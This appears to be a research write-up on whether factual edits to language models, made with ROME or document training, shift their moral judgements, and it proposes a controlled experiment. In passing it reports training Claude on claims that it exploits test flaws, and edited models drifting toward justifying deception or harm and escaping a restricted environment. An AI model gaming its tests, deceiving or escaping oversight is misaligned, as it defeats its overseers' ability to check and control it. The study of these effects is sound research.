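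On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that relied on the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9 per cent in the original model to 86 per cent after training on 10,000 facts. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much less in the trained model's middle layers. Its beliefs held up less well when challenged than those from separate document training, but it kept most of its ability to tell real facts from invented ones.

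Facts about the model itself are a special case. Anthropic trained models on documents saying either that Claude often exploits flaws in its tests or that it never does, to see whether descriptions without demonstrations would change behavior. A change would not be good evidence that the edit had leaked into the model's values, because facts about how Claude behaves are relevant to a model predicting what Claude will do.

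### Do fact edits change moral behaviour?

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* that factual edits can affect values, though they measured text rather than projections along value directions. They made ten factual edits to Llama 3 8B with ROME. On a benchmark covering 135 traits and opinions, the model's probability of agreeing with a statement changed by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. They then had one AI model describe how the original and edited models' longer answers differed, and another use each description to guess which model had written new answers.

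On average, 41 of the 135 descriptions passed this test. Some described what the team calls ethical drift, where the edited model was more willing to justify deception or harm. But these differences were weak. Three examples, about maximizing one's impact, escaping a restricted environment and deceiving for good ends, had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.60. On answers about other subjects, the description about escaping scored 0.49, no better than guessing. When the team used a different AI model as the judge, only 9 to 29 descriptions passed, depending on the settings.

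When asked about entertainers, the edited model also drifted into politics, especially topics related to Albania and the Soviet Union. One of the edits concerned Tirana, Albania's capital, so we would expect this drift if unrelated inputs overlap with the edited keys. The drift also suggests that the edits disrupted the model more generally. Without a comparison with random edits of the same size, we can't rule out that the ethical drift is part of that disruption. Descriptions often combine several differences, so the judge may not have relied on the ethical ones.

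Direct edits to moral judgements seem to stay more contained. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) edited GPT-2 XL to associate acts with unusual judgements, such as saying that cheating on an exam shows "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". The editing method ROME almost always produced the new judgement, and changed probabilities for neighbouring acts by only 0.0004 on average. But it scored only 0.27 out of 1 when the researchers reworded the act. The edit seems to have depended so closely on its key that many relevant inputs failed to trigger it, along with most unrelated ones.

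Ripa and Davies acknowledge that their test of neighbouring judgements is limited. It measures absolute changes in probability, so a rare word could become many times more likely with almost no effect on the score. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) similarly reports that editing the ethical behaviour of AI agents caused little disruption to general knowledge and reasoning. Neither experiment shows how editing a fact affects values.

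### A direct test

A better experiment would cross the pleasantness of the edited facts with their moral relevance. Invented subjects would help, because the model has no earlier beliefs about them that might make some edits harder than others. For example:

| | Morally relevant | Not morally relevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Pleasant** | The Orvane Trust fed thousands of hungry children. | The Orvane Valley has warm, sunny winters. |
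| **Unpleasant** | The Orvane Trust stole food from thousands of hungry children. | The Orvane Valley has cold, foggy winters. |

The edits should match in the length of δ and in how much they raise the probability of the new fact. The main outcome would be the model's ratings of several hundred acts unrelated to any of the facts, such as shoplifting or returning a lost wallet. Researchers would also record the acts' projections along moral and valence directions before and after each edit. They would ask a few related questions, such as whether it is good to donate to the Orvane Trust, to check that the model still makes proper inferences.

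If edits leak pleasantness, unrelated acts should receive lower ratings after edits about theft and fog than after edits about charity and sunshine. If they leak only moral goodness, ratings should differ between theft and charity but not between fog and sunshine. If all four kinds of edit change the ratings as much as a random δ of the same length does, general disruption is the likely cause. The experiment would need many facts of each kind, because hundreds of ratings from one edited model all reflect the same edit.

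Researchers could then repeat the weight edits with the component along m removed. If the unrelated ratings returned to normal, the leak probably ran through m. If the projections along m returned to normal but the ratings did not, the effect must have come through another direction or started in later layers. Researchers could also put the same facts into prompts and synthetic documents written in a neutral tone. Sutradhar and Roger's model would be especially convenient because a researcher could change the fact without retraining it.
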